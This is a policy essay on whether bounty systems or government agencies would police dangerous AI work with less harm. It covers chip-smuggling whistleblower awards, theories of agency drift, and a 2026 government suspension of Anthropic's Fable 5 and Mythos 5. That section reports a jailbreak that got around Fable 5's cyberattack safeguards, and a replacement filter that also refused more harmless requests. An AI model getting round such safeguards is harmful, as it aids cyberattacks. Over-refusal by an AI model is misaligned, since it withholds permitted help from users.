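The closest existing proposal in AI policy is the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report chip smuggling. US export rules restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but IAPS considers enforcement by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security seriously lacking. The act would give the bureau a reward programme modelled on the SEC's.

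The Senate passed the bill without objection on May 20, 2026. Under the text in the Congressional Record (2026), a whistleblower whose information led to a fine could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. If a smuggler paid a $50 million fine, the award would be $5 million to $15 million, but if the smuggler was a shell company that could pay only $1 million, it would be at most $300,000. The Commerce Secretary "may" pay an award but doesn't have to, so the promise is weaker than the SEC's.

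The bill includes most of the safeguards that England lacked. Whistleblowers must provide original information, and can receive an award only if they submit it under penalty of perjury. The department has 60 days to decide whether a report is credible, and must investigate if it is. It can ban people who repeatedly send reports that aren't credible. People can report anonymously, even from abroad, though they may have to identify themselves to collect the money.

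The bill also reduces the temptation to wait. It covers attempts and conspiracies as well as completed violations, so an employee who learns of a planned shipment doesn't have to let the chips leave the country to qualify for an award. Officials would also consider how timely the information was when setting the award. Some temptation remains, because a completed sale may bring a larger fine than a failed attempt.

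Two parts of the bill look less suited to its purpose. Officers who handle legal violations internally, and people who do compliance checks or internal audits, usually can't get an award for what they learn in that role until 120 days after they tell their company. They can qualify sooner if they reasonably believe that the company is obstructing an investigation or that reporting is necessary to prevent "significant financial harm". That test suits a securities law, but smuggled chips mainly endanger national security. A compliance officer who saw chips on their way to a Chinese military laboratory could report them at once, but might have to wait four months to qualify for an award.

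The chip bill's other weakness is that it has no explicit rule to reduce or deny awards to people who help create the offence they report. The False Claims Act allows a court to reduce the award of someone who planned the fraud, and denies any award to someone convicted of taking part. The chip bill refuses awards for information obtained through a crime, which might exclude an organiser, but an explicit rule would be safer. Without one, a broker could try to arrange a sale to China through a partner and then collect a share of the partner's fine.

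The bill isn't law yet and now needs the House's approval, according to the Office of Senator Mike Rounds in *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. Members of both parties support a companion bill there, including John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, whose endorsements the Office of Representative Kean published. If the House doesn't pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

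### AI whistleblower laws

The main laws for AI whistleblowers protect them from retaliation but don't pay them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who report a serious danger, but it protects only those whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside the safety team who notices an illegal training run may have to rely on more general employment law. The act also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

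The European Union's general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley's 2025 US bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would let employees who lost their jobs for reporting AI dangers seek reinstatement and double back pay. The chip bill offers both remedies and a possible award.

Protecting whistleblowers may not be enough to persuade many people to come forward. Dyck and his co-authors argued that keeping one's job is a small reward if colleagues shun the whistleblower, and no reward if the company collapses. The few companies at the frontier of AI offer unusually high pay, much of it in shares whose value a scandal could destroy. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit agreements under which former employees could have lost shares they had already earned if they criticised the company.

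Protecting whistleblowers also has an advantage over paying them, because protection can cover warnings about something dangerous but legal. The American reward programmes pay only when a company has broken a law and owes money, so an employee who warned that a lawful experiment could get out of control would receive no reward.

Legislators could combine the two by adding a reward to an AI safety law, but the reward would depend on the size of the fines. California's law caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 30 per cent share would be at most $300,000, which is less than many frontier researchers earn in a year. The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum fine of €600 million, and a 10 per cent share of that would be €60 million. California would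 have to raise its fines considerably for a share of them to compensate an employee for risking a career.

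## Why do public agencies drift from the purpose they are given?

The American reward programmes depend on officials who read the tips, investigate the credible ones and decide how much to pay. These officials don't get a share of the fine, but they still have careers, budgets and reputations to look after. Economists and political scientists have several conflicting theories of how such interests pull an agency away from its purpose. One predicts that agencies will do too much, and another that they will protect the industry they oversee.

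### From the voter to the firm

Voters elect legislators, who pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it. The agency hires inspectors, who visit firms. Each step creates a principal-agent problem, because the people giving the instructions see only part of what happens next.

| Who relies on whom | What they can't easily observe |
|---|---|
| Voters on legislators | Who weakened a bill in committee, and whether the law worked |
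| Legislators on the agency | What the work really costs, and which violations nobody looked for |
| The agency on its inspectors | How carefully an inspector looked before closing a file |
| Inspectors on the firm | What the firm does after the inspector leaves |

If each of these four steps delivered 90% of what the people one level up had asked for, about two-thirds of what voters wanted would get done (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Real losses are less regular, and sometimes one part of the chain makes up for another, as when a court orders a lazy agency to act.

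Legislators don't have time to watch an agency continuously. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz pointed out in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) that the US Congress mostly waits for someone to complain, much as a city relies on fire alarms instead of sending firefighters to look for smoke. This takes little effort, and it works well when the people an agency has harmed know about the harm. A firm whose permit is three months late will call its representative, but someone who has breathed slightly dirtier air for twenty years may not know that an inspector missed anything.

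### Officials who want bigger budgets

In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen argued that officials try to enlarge their agency's budget because a bigger budget tends to bring better pay, prestige and promotion. They also know much more than legislators about what the work costs. An agency can therefore offer a single package of work at a single price, which legislators must accept or reject without being able to tell whether a smaller package would be better.

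Suppose the first inspection of the year is worth £1,000 to the public, each further inspection is worth £1 less than the one before, and every inspection costs £400. The legislature should buy about 600 inspections, since each one after that is worth less than it costs. It would pay £240,000 for benefits of £420,000, a gain of £180,000. But the agency offers 1,200 inspections for £480,000, or none. The benefits of 1,200 inspections also come to about £480,000, so the legislature has no reason to refuse, and the £180,000 gain is lost to inspections that cost more than they are worth.

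The evidence for Niskanen's theory that officials try to maximise their budgets is fairly weak. In *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat* (1989), Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found that working for a fast-growing agency did little to raise American federal employees' pay. The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued in 1991 that senior officials would often rather run a small office that advises ministers than a large one full of routine work. Niskanen later changed the theory to say that officials try to maximise the slack in their budget (the money beyond the minimum needed to do the work) instead of its total size. That seems more plausible, but it is harder to test because outsiders can't see the slack.

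### Agencies that serve the industry

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the best-known account of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Stigler thought that industries often want regulation because it can keep out competitors. A rule that raises the price of a flight by $5 costs each passenger too little to campaign against, but it may be worth millions to an airline. The airline therefore hires lobbyists and supports politicians who favor the rule, while most passengers never hear about it.

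Stigler drew some of his evidence from the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Stigler also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new major airline to start up since the board's creation in 1938.

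Seven years later, Congress deregulated the airlines, as the board's own chairman, Alfred Kahn, had urged. The board closed at the end of 1984. This is hard to square with Stigler's theory, because most of the big airlines had opposed deregulation, and with Niskanen's, because officials who want bigger budgets don't usually push to abolish their own agencies. Capture happens, but it isn't inevitable. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss warned in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that people are often too quick to diagnose it. A rule that suits an industry may result from lobbying, but it may also be sensible, or a mistake.

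### Work and results that nobody can see

James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, doubted that one motive could explain how agencies behave. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), he asked whether managers can observe what their staff do, and whether anyone can observe the results. A tax office can observe both, because it can count the returns its staff process and the money that comes in. An army in peacetime can watch its soldiers drill but can't tell whether it would win a war. In battle, its commanders can see who is winning but often not what each soldier is doing. Police managers can see little of what officers do on patrol or what the patrols achieve.

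When managers can't see results, they tend to supervise procedure, and staff learn that following the rules matters more than achieving anything. When managers can't see the work either, they often fall back on whatever they can count. Wilson noted that the US workplace safety agency had found accidents easier to deal with than disease. Anyone can see that a worker has fallen off a platform, but a cancer may appear fifteen years after the exposure and may have another cause. An agency that had to prevent AI catastrophes would have an even harder time.

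Wilson built this account from case studies, so it is more useful for identifying what might go wrong than for predicting how often it will. An agency can also move from one category to another. For example, if it starts sending a second inspector to repeat some of the measurements, it can observe work that it couldn't before.

### An inspector with ten hours

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, rewarding those tasks can draw effort away from the others.

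Suppose an inspector has ten hours a week for casework. An ordinary file takes one hour and prevents £100 of harm. Investigating a firm that may be hiding a dangerous leak would take all ten hours and prevent £5,000 of harm. The agency pays £20 for each file closed, so the inspector can earn £200 from ten ordinary files or £20 from the leak investigation. The inspector spends the whole week on ordinary files, which prevents £1,000 of harm instead of £5,000. Doubling the rate to £40 would widen the gap in pay from £180 to £360.

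The agency might try paying £250 for the hard case. This would work if the agency could tell a proper investigation from a bad one, but it only sees that the file is closed. The inspector can spend an hour on the case, report that there was no leak, and use the other nine hours on ordinary files. The inspector then earns £250 plus £180, or £430, and the leak continues.

Random checks can fix this if the penalty is large enough. If the agency rechecks one hard case in five, the penalty for skimping has to be more than £900, so that a fifth of it outweighs the extra £180. Taking back the £250 would not be enough. If the agency rechecked every hard case, a penalty just above £180 would work.

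Holmström and Milgrom showed that a flat salary can be better than any bonus. Inspectors on a salary lose no pay by taking hard cases, so instructions, professional pride or curiosity can determine which cases they take. An employer can also separate the jobs, for instance by giving hard cases to a special unit on a fixed salary and paying other inspectors by the file.

But workers don't always neglect what nobody measures. *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011), by Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman, reports a trial in Indian primary schools that paid teachers bonuses if their pupils did better in maths and language. The pupils improved in those subjects, and also in science and social studies, which carried no bonus. Learning to read presumably helps with both. The evidence from the English waiting-time targets was mixed, since some hospitals neglected work that had no target and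 others apparently didn't. The theory is most worrying when tasks compete for the same hours and doing one doesn't help with the other, as in the inspector's case.

### Blame for approving and blame for blocking

An official who approves a harmful product can expect an inquiry at which the victims give evidence. Blocking a useful product usually harms people too, but they rarely know it. When a patient dies whom a blocked drug would have saved, the death looks like any other from that disease.

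Suppose a new drug has a 90 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 10 per cent chance of killing 500 people. Approving it would save 850 lives on average. But suppose the public blames the official for every death the drug causes, and for only one in fifty of the deaths it could have prevented. On average, the official would be blamed for 50 deaths after approving the drug (10 per cent of 500) and 18 after rejecting it (90 per cent of 1,000, divided by 50), so an official who wants to avoid blame will reject it.

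The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a fairly good example of this drift. In 1962 President Kennedy gave a well-deserved medal to Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer who had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. But Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency in the 1970s, complained that he couldn't find one case of a congressional committee investigating the FDA for failing to approve a drug.

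By convention, a drug trial counts as a success only if a useless drug would have had at most a 2.5 per cent chance of doing so well. With a looser threshold the agency would approve more useless drugs, and with a tighter one it would reject more useful ones. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used American data on the burden of disease to weigh these two errors and calculate the least harmful threshold for each of 25 deadly diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, the best threshold was 27.9 per cent, about eleven times the usual one. For prostate cancer it was 1.2 per cent, so the usual threshold was too lenient.

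The table illustrates the trade-off with 1,000 useless drugs and 1,000 useful ones. It assumes that all trials are the same size and large enough for the usual threshold to detect 80 per cent of the useful drugs.

| Threshold | Useless drugs approved | Useful drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% (best for prostate cancer) | 12 | 293 |
| 2.5% (usual) | 25 | 200 |
| 27.9% (best for pancreatic cancer) | 279 | 13 |

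An agency that moves from the usual threshold to 27.9 per cent approves 254 additional useless drugs and 187 additional useful ones. That is a good trade for patients who would otherwise die within months, but not for those who may live for decades and would have to endure the side effects.

If fear of blame were the whole explanation, the usual threshold should be too strict for every disease. The result for prostate cancer suggests that one customary threshold can't suit diseases with such different stakes. The FDA uses judgement as well as thresholds, so the calculation is more a criticism of the convention than a measurement of how officials behave.

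Officials can also be blamed for delays. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to drugs, and in 1992 the agency created a quicker approval route for treatments of serious diseases. Carpenter found in a 2002 study that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease got more media coverage or had a richer organisation campaigning for its patients. Officials seem to respond to the victims they hear from, so the penalty is most lopsided when the people harmed by a delay don't know it harmed them.

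### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its dirtier factories to get an independent pollution audit every year since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too much pollution could expect to lose the customer to a more lenient one. The average audit cost a factory about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), but taking all the samples properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking the samples.

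*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of a different arrangement, run with the state's pollution board. The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for the new system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

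Near the end, the engineers also secretly repeated some readings at the other factories. The table shows the share of airborne particle readings that fell just under the legal limit (75 to 100 per cent of it).

| | Auditors' reports | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that chose their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Factories under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Auditors chosen by the factories were making up their numbers. They reported that 7 per cent of particle readings were over the limit, while independent checks found that 59 per cent were. A cluster of readings just under a limit can be innocent, if factories clean up exactly as much as they have to, or a sign of capture, if officials have set the limit at a level the industry already meets. The independent checks ruled out both explanations here.

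Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as legal. The new system cut this by about 80 per cent. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from choosing more honest auditors. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they couldn't tell how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect.

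The factories then polluted less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty policies, puts the fall at 28 per cent. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the board kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for those far over the limit, so a factory slightly over it had little to fear from an honest report. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system also enlarged the average fall. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank by between a third and a half, though there was probably still a fall.

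For years the pollution board barely looked at its audits, and even honest audits are of little use if nobody reads them. Manufacturers went to court to get rid of the audits for this reason. According to a teaching case from the Harvard Kennedy School (2016), the Gujarat High Court ruled against the manufacturers in 2010 and ordered the board to make sure the data "does not collect dust in the archives".

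In 2015 Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state, for a fixed fee, so neither auditors nor officials could choose who audited which firm. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that also require random assignment. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and an auditor's listed duties still include audits that firms commission themselves. If firms could negotiate fees again, the auditor offering the lowest price might once more be one who skips the site visit.

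### Police who keep what they seize

Under civil forfeiture, American police can seize money or property they suspect is connected to a crime, even if no court ever convicts the owner. Before 1984, many states let police keep none of what they seized. That year Congress tried to encourage police to pursue drug crime by letting local forces keep up to 90 per cent, later 80 per cent, if they passed the case to the federal government.

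Police didn't keep all the money they seized, because counties cut police budgets when seizures rose (Baicker and Jacobson, 2007, *Finders keepers*). An earlier version of the study (Baicker and Jacobson, 2004) used federal records from 48 states and state records from five. It estimated that counties took back at least a dollar for each dollar that police seized through the federal scheme, though with a wide margin of error. For seizures under state law, the estimate was only 25 to 40 cents and could have been zero. Counties in deficit took back more. Unlike the legislators in Niskanen's model, who could only accept or refuse an agency's offer, these counties noticed the extra income and spent it on courts, prisons and welfare.

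Police also responded to how much they could keep. In the 2004 version, an extra 10 percentage points of the proceeds for police under state law was associated with about 19 cents more in seizures per resident, compared with an average of $1.14. Where counties took back relatively little, the increase was 9 cents larger. Police in those places also made more drug arrests, but a smaller share were for selling drugs. Baicker and Jacobson mention that New York police in the 1980s set up roadblocks on the side of a motorway where they would find buyers carrying cash, rather than the side with dealers carrying drugs. But the incentive did some of what Congress wanted. The published study found that heroin prices rose, a sign that dealing had become more costly.

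Kantor, Kitchens and Pawlowski (2017), in *Civil Asset Forfeiture, Crime, and Police Incentives*, measured the wider effects of the 1984 law. Police in Florida and Texas could already keep nearly everything under state law, so the federal offer changed little for them, whereas in California and New York it changed a great deal. The researchers compared counties in these two kinds of state from 1977 to 1992. Where the law gave police more to gain:

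- reported crime fell by about 17 per cent, mostly through fewer thefts and burglaries;
- drug arrests rose by about 37 per cent from 1988 onwards;
- deaths on the roads rose by 18 to 23 per cent.

The most likely reason for the road deaths is that police moved from traffic patrols to drug work, although the researchers had no direct records of patrols. This is the inspector's problem on a large scale, because a police department loses no money when it fails to stop a drunk driver but can buy equipment with cash it seizes from a car. The road deaths belong in *C* in the net-value formula, so a reader who trusts all three results has to weigh them against a substantial fall in crime.

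The fall in crime is the least certain of the three, because the 1984 law also changed sentencing and bail, and crime started falling before drug arrests rose. In 2015 New Mexico abolished civil forfeiture and sent the proceeds of criminal forfeiture to the state's general fund. A peer-reviewed study by the Institute for Justice (2024), a law firm that campaigns against forfeiture, compared nine years of New Mexico's monthly figures with those of Colorado and Texas and found no significant change in crime or arrests after the reform. Forfeiture may have deterred thieves in the 1980s, when it was new, but no longer did by 2015.

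There is more agreement that police use seizures to raise money. *Fighting Crime or Raising Revenue*, a study by the economist Brian Kelly that the firm published, found that a one-percentage-point rise in local unemployment was associated with 9 per cent more seizures through the federal scheme. *To Serve and Collect* (Makowsky and colleagues, 2019) found that when local governments ran deficits in states that let police keep more of the proceeds, arrests for drug offences and drunk driving rose among Black and Hispanic people but not among white people.

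States that tried to remove the incentive often left a way around the reform. *Civil Asset Forfeiture Laws and Equitable Sharing Activity by the Police* followed nearly 600 police agencies from 2000 to 2012 and found that those under stricter state laws collected more through the federal scheme. A state can send forfeiture money to its schools or general fund, but police still have a reason to seize property if they can use the federal scheme instead and receive 80 per cent of the proceeds.

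## Would an agency or a bounty system police AI with less harm?

An agency and a bounty system can go wrong in similar ways. American police who keep part of what they seize, for example, are public officials with a bounty hunter's incentives. A legislature that wanted to halt dangerous AI work would still have to decide how far to rely on each. Critics of bounties say that hunters may take hush money, make false accusations or wait for an offence to finish before they act. Defenders can answer that officials also protect their friends and neglect work that nobody measures, so it is unfair to compare a realistic bounty system with an agency that always does its job.

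The defenders are right that a bounty system should be compared with a real agency rather than an ideal one. Suppose an ideal agency would cut the probability of catastrophe by 3 percentage points, a real agency would cut it by 1, and a bounty system would cut it by 1.5. Someone who compared the bounty system with the ideal agency would reject it, even though it would reduce the risk more than the real agency would. Polinsky's argument for public enforcement has this weakness.

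Bounties wouldn't necessarily do better. Nobody has real figures for either system, and if the bounty system cut the risk by only 0.5 points, the flawed agency would be better. Both could also be worse than doing nothing. If the agency raised the risk by 1 point and the bounty system by 0.5, the bounty system would be better, but legislators should adopt neither.

Bounties should be judged as realistically as agencies. Agencies have long records that include their scandals, whereas the fine-insured bounty is still only a proposal, so nobody has had a chance to exploit it. A bounty system would also depend on officials, because legislators would define the offence and judges would decide the cases. A company that could persuade a legislature to pass a weak law for an agency could therefore get a weak law for bounty hunters too. A bounty system would mainly avoid the discretion of inspectors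 and prosecutors, who choose which offences to pursue.

### The case against government regulators

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2024; not the Tabarrok of the bail study) argued that people who fear AI should not want governments to control it. He reasoned that politicians have little reason to prevent a global catastrophe, because most of the victims would live in other countries and the harm might come long after the next election. They have much stronger reasons to build AI weapons and to protect well-organised groups at home. He cited nuclear technology as a precedent, since governments regulated civilian nuclear power so strictly that the industry stagnated, while they raced each other to build bombs.

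Tabarrok also warned that campaigners can lose control of a law they have won. In 1970, American environmentalists won the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. According to Tabarrok, the act now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar and wind farms, so it slows the move away from fossil fuels.

In the online replies, one commenter asked why anyone would instead trust companies that care about the next quarter's profits. Tabarrok answered that owners do care about the distant future, because it affects what they can sell their assets for. A farmer about to retire won't ruin the soil, since that would lower the price of the farm. But the sale price doesn't give the farmer the same reason to keep pesticide out of a neighbour's well. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would likewise fall on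 people other than the company's owners, and Tabarrok conceded that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways.

Another commenter, tlevin, accepted that governments will regulate AI badly by default, but pointed out that this doesn't make every proposal harmful. Tabarrok would have to show that the environmental act is a better guide to AI law than successes such as the bans on leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals. Staying silent also wouldn't stop others from lobbying for bad rules.

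Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, was frustrated that Tabarrok seemed to think supporters of regulation had overlooked all this. Kokotajlo himself had thought regulatory capture was the most likely outcome, but he still wanted to try regulation because "worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed". He compared it to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it.

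Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, distrusted this reasoning. He thought strong regulation might itself cause a catastrophe, either by enabling a totalitarian state or because governments turned out to be worse than companies at making AI safe. Suppose a policy removes half of the existing risk but adds 10 percentage points of its own. Someone who puts the existing risk at 80 per cent would expect it to fall to 50, while someone who puts it at 10 per cent would expect it to rise to 15. They can therefore disagree about the policy even if they agree about what the government will do wrong.

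*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, makes the case through four short stories:

- A safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities. Her manager orders her to work instead on its trouble recognising people with facial tattoos or piercings, because that is what the regulator checks.
- A small group asks for compute for a harmless experiment on how models work inside. The regulator refuses, while approving huge requests from defence contractors whose paperwork fits its forms.
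- The United States shuts down its AI laboratories. Researchers move abroad, and within one to four years the same danger returns in countries that care less about safety.
- A law requires a licence to train large models. It wipes out freely shared models and leaves three companies in control of much of the economy.

1a3orn doesn't expect all four patterns, some of which rule out others, but strongly expects more than one if heavy regulation passes. The stories are useful for finding weak points in a bill, but not for estimating how likely each failure is.

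These stories also don't all favor bounties. A bounty system would avoid the problem in the second story because no official would hand out compute, although bounty hunters might prefer to sue the same small group. Ruinous private fines would give American researchers as much reason to leave as a public ban would. The licensing law creates the monopoly in the last story, whoever enforces it.

In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui made a similar complaint about real proposals. Amodei had called for compulsory outside testing of models above a compute threshold. Anthropic already does much of this testing, so the rule would cost it little, while start-ups and universities would struggle to pay. A high enough threshold would exempt most start-ups and universities, but it wouldn't help a new competitor trying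 to reach the frontier.

### When blocking too much is useful

Fear of blame can make officials block too much, as drug regulators sometimes do. An advocate of a halt could see this as a reason to choose an agency, because delaying a harmless model makes the policy more burdensome, while approving a dangerous one could be fatal.

The harm could still be large. Matthew Barnett noted that about 0.7 per cent of people died each year before the pandemic. If advanced AI would have saved all of them, a one-year pause would have to cut the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. This calculation overstates AI's benefit, since no technology would end all deaths in its first year. Kokotajlo thought a pause right around the arrival of AGI would improve the odds by at least 10 percentage points. Barnett thought such a pause might meet his threshold,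 but doubted the explanations he had heard of how it would make AI safer.

The argument for a cautious agency is much weaker if some projects are exempt. Suppose commercial laboratories account for 7 points of risk and an exempt military project for 3. Blocking all the laboratories would at first cut the total from 10 points to 3, but the military project could then hire their staff and use their chips. If this quadrupled the military project's risk, the total would rise to 12 points, more than before the ban, even though the agency had refused every application it received.

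David Mathers, replying to Tabarrok, thought military AI was a poor reason to oppose rules on civilian AI. He argued that a government can spend heavily on military AI whether or not it restricts companies, and that slowing companies would slow the armed forces too, because companies do most of the basic research. The reply holds if the military depends on commercial models, but not if the government takes over the research itself or lets a favoured company continue as a defence contractor.

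Kokotajlo worried about a "selective pause" in which the largest companies carry on. He thought a complete pause would be harder to capture than a subtler rule, because officials would have fewer exceptions to grant. He also wanted companies to report publicly what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret project.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government switched off two of the world's most capable AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for more than two weeks. Anthropic had released both on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

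On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department imposing export controls on two of its models. No foreign national could use either model without a licence, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

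The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. The administration and Anthropic disagree about almost everything else. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the model or withdraw it. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness." A source close to Anthropic told the outlet that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

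Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same software flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order only took away capabilities that attackers could get elsewhere.

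The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. Export law restricts the release of technology, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its code or weights. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23.

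On June 26 the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also refused harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them and a significant amount of compute.

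The power to withdraw a model within hours is valuable if the danger is real. In this case, the government stopped people from using two models but didn't stop Anthropic from training the next one. Rozenshtein pointed out that controls on foreign staff could even shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

People also had reasons to suspect a political motive. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, added that Anthropic was preparing to go public, and investors would worry about a company whose products the government could turn off at will. Anthropic therefore had a strong incentive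 to make concessions whether or not the original complaint was sound.

None of this proves that the order was a punishment. Nolan reported that officials later made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because it had similar capabilities, so Anthropic wasn't the only target. The tip also came from a major Anthropic investor, which had little to gain from a baseless attack on the company. But nothing in the process would have protected Anthropic if the accuser had been a rival.

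In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and hadn't needed to. S&P Global (2026) reported that members of both parties questioned the bureau's approach. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. But the bureau does not always block too much. It had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, its longest gap since 2008. A halt that relies on an agency's caution needs that caution to be consistent.

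### Fixed rules and official judgement

A fixed rule would have prevented some of this trouble. If the law had listed the abilities that a public model must not have, Anthropic could have tested for them before the release, and officials would have had to name the banned ability they found. But companies can stay just inside a fixed limit.

*Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicts that companies will pass off dangerous new models as slight improvements on old ones to avoid paying for new certification. It compares this to the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing presented as a version of the existing 737, reducing the need for new approvals and pilot training. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

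An official with discretion can judge a model by what it does rather than how it is labelled, but can also let a friend's model through. Suppose there are ten dangerous projects. Under a fixed rule, four find a loophole and six stop. An official recognises nine as dangerous but exempts three with powerful backers, so six stop again. The two systems are equally strict by this count, but skilled lawyers help projects escape the rule, while political connections help them escape the official. For AI, the best-connected projects may also be the largest and most dangerous.

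The choice between rules and discretion limits the choice between bounties and agencies. A bounty hunter has to prove a violation in court, which is feasible for a rule such as "no training run above this size". Proving that a company's monthly risk of causing a catastrophe had exceeded 1 per cent would be much harder, since experts could disagree about the risk by a factor of ten. Rules based on estimates of risk therefore need an agency, or at least an official body to make the estimate before any hunter can sue.

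Legislators can also combine the two by setting a fixed threshold for which models officials must examine and letting the officials judge each one. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A law could keep the speed of the June order by letting officials block a model at once, but the block would lapse after, say, 14 days unless they gave a judge their technical reasons. The judge could see secret evidence in private. Officials would also have to record every exemption, including military ones, because an unjustified exemption is as serious an abuse as an unjustified block.

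### Paying private regulators to catch violations

A third possibility is to license private companies as regulators and require each AI developer to hire one. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study how a government should pay these regulators. In the model, each regulator decides whether to invest in good tests. Developers see this decision, then choose whether to work safely or skip precautions to go faster. Over time, regulators and developers copy their highest-earning peers.

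The obvious method is to pay a regulator a bounty for each unsafe developer it catches. The alternative, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, is to pay every regulator in advance and take the money back from any regulator that the government finds missed a violation.

In their main example, good tests cost a regulator 1 unit and catch an unsafe developer 60 per cent of the time. A regulator without them catches nobody. The payment is 1.2 units under either method. These are the regulator's profits:

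| How developers behave | Bounty, good tests | Bounty, no tests | Vigilant pay, good tests | Vigilant pay, no tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Safe only if the regulator has good tests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

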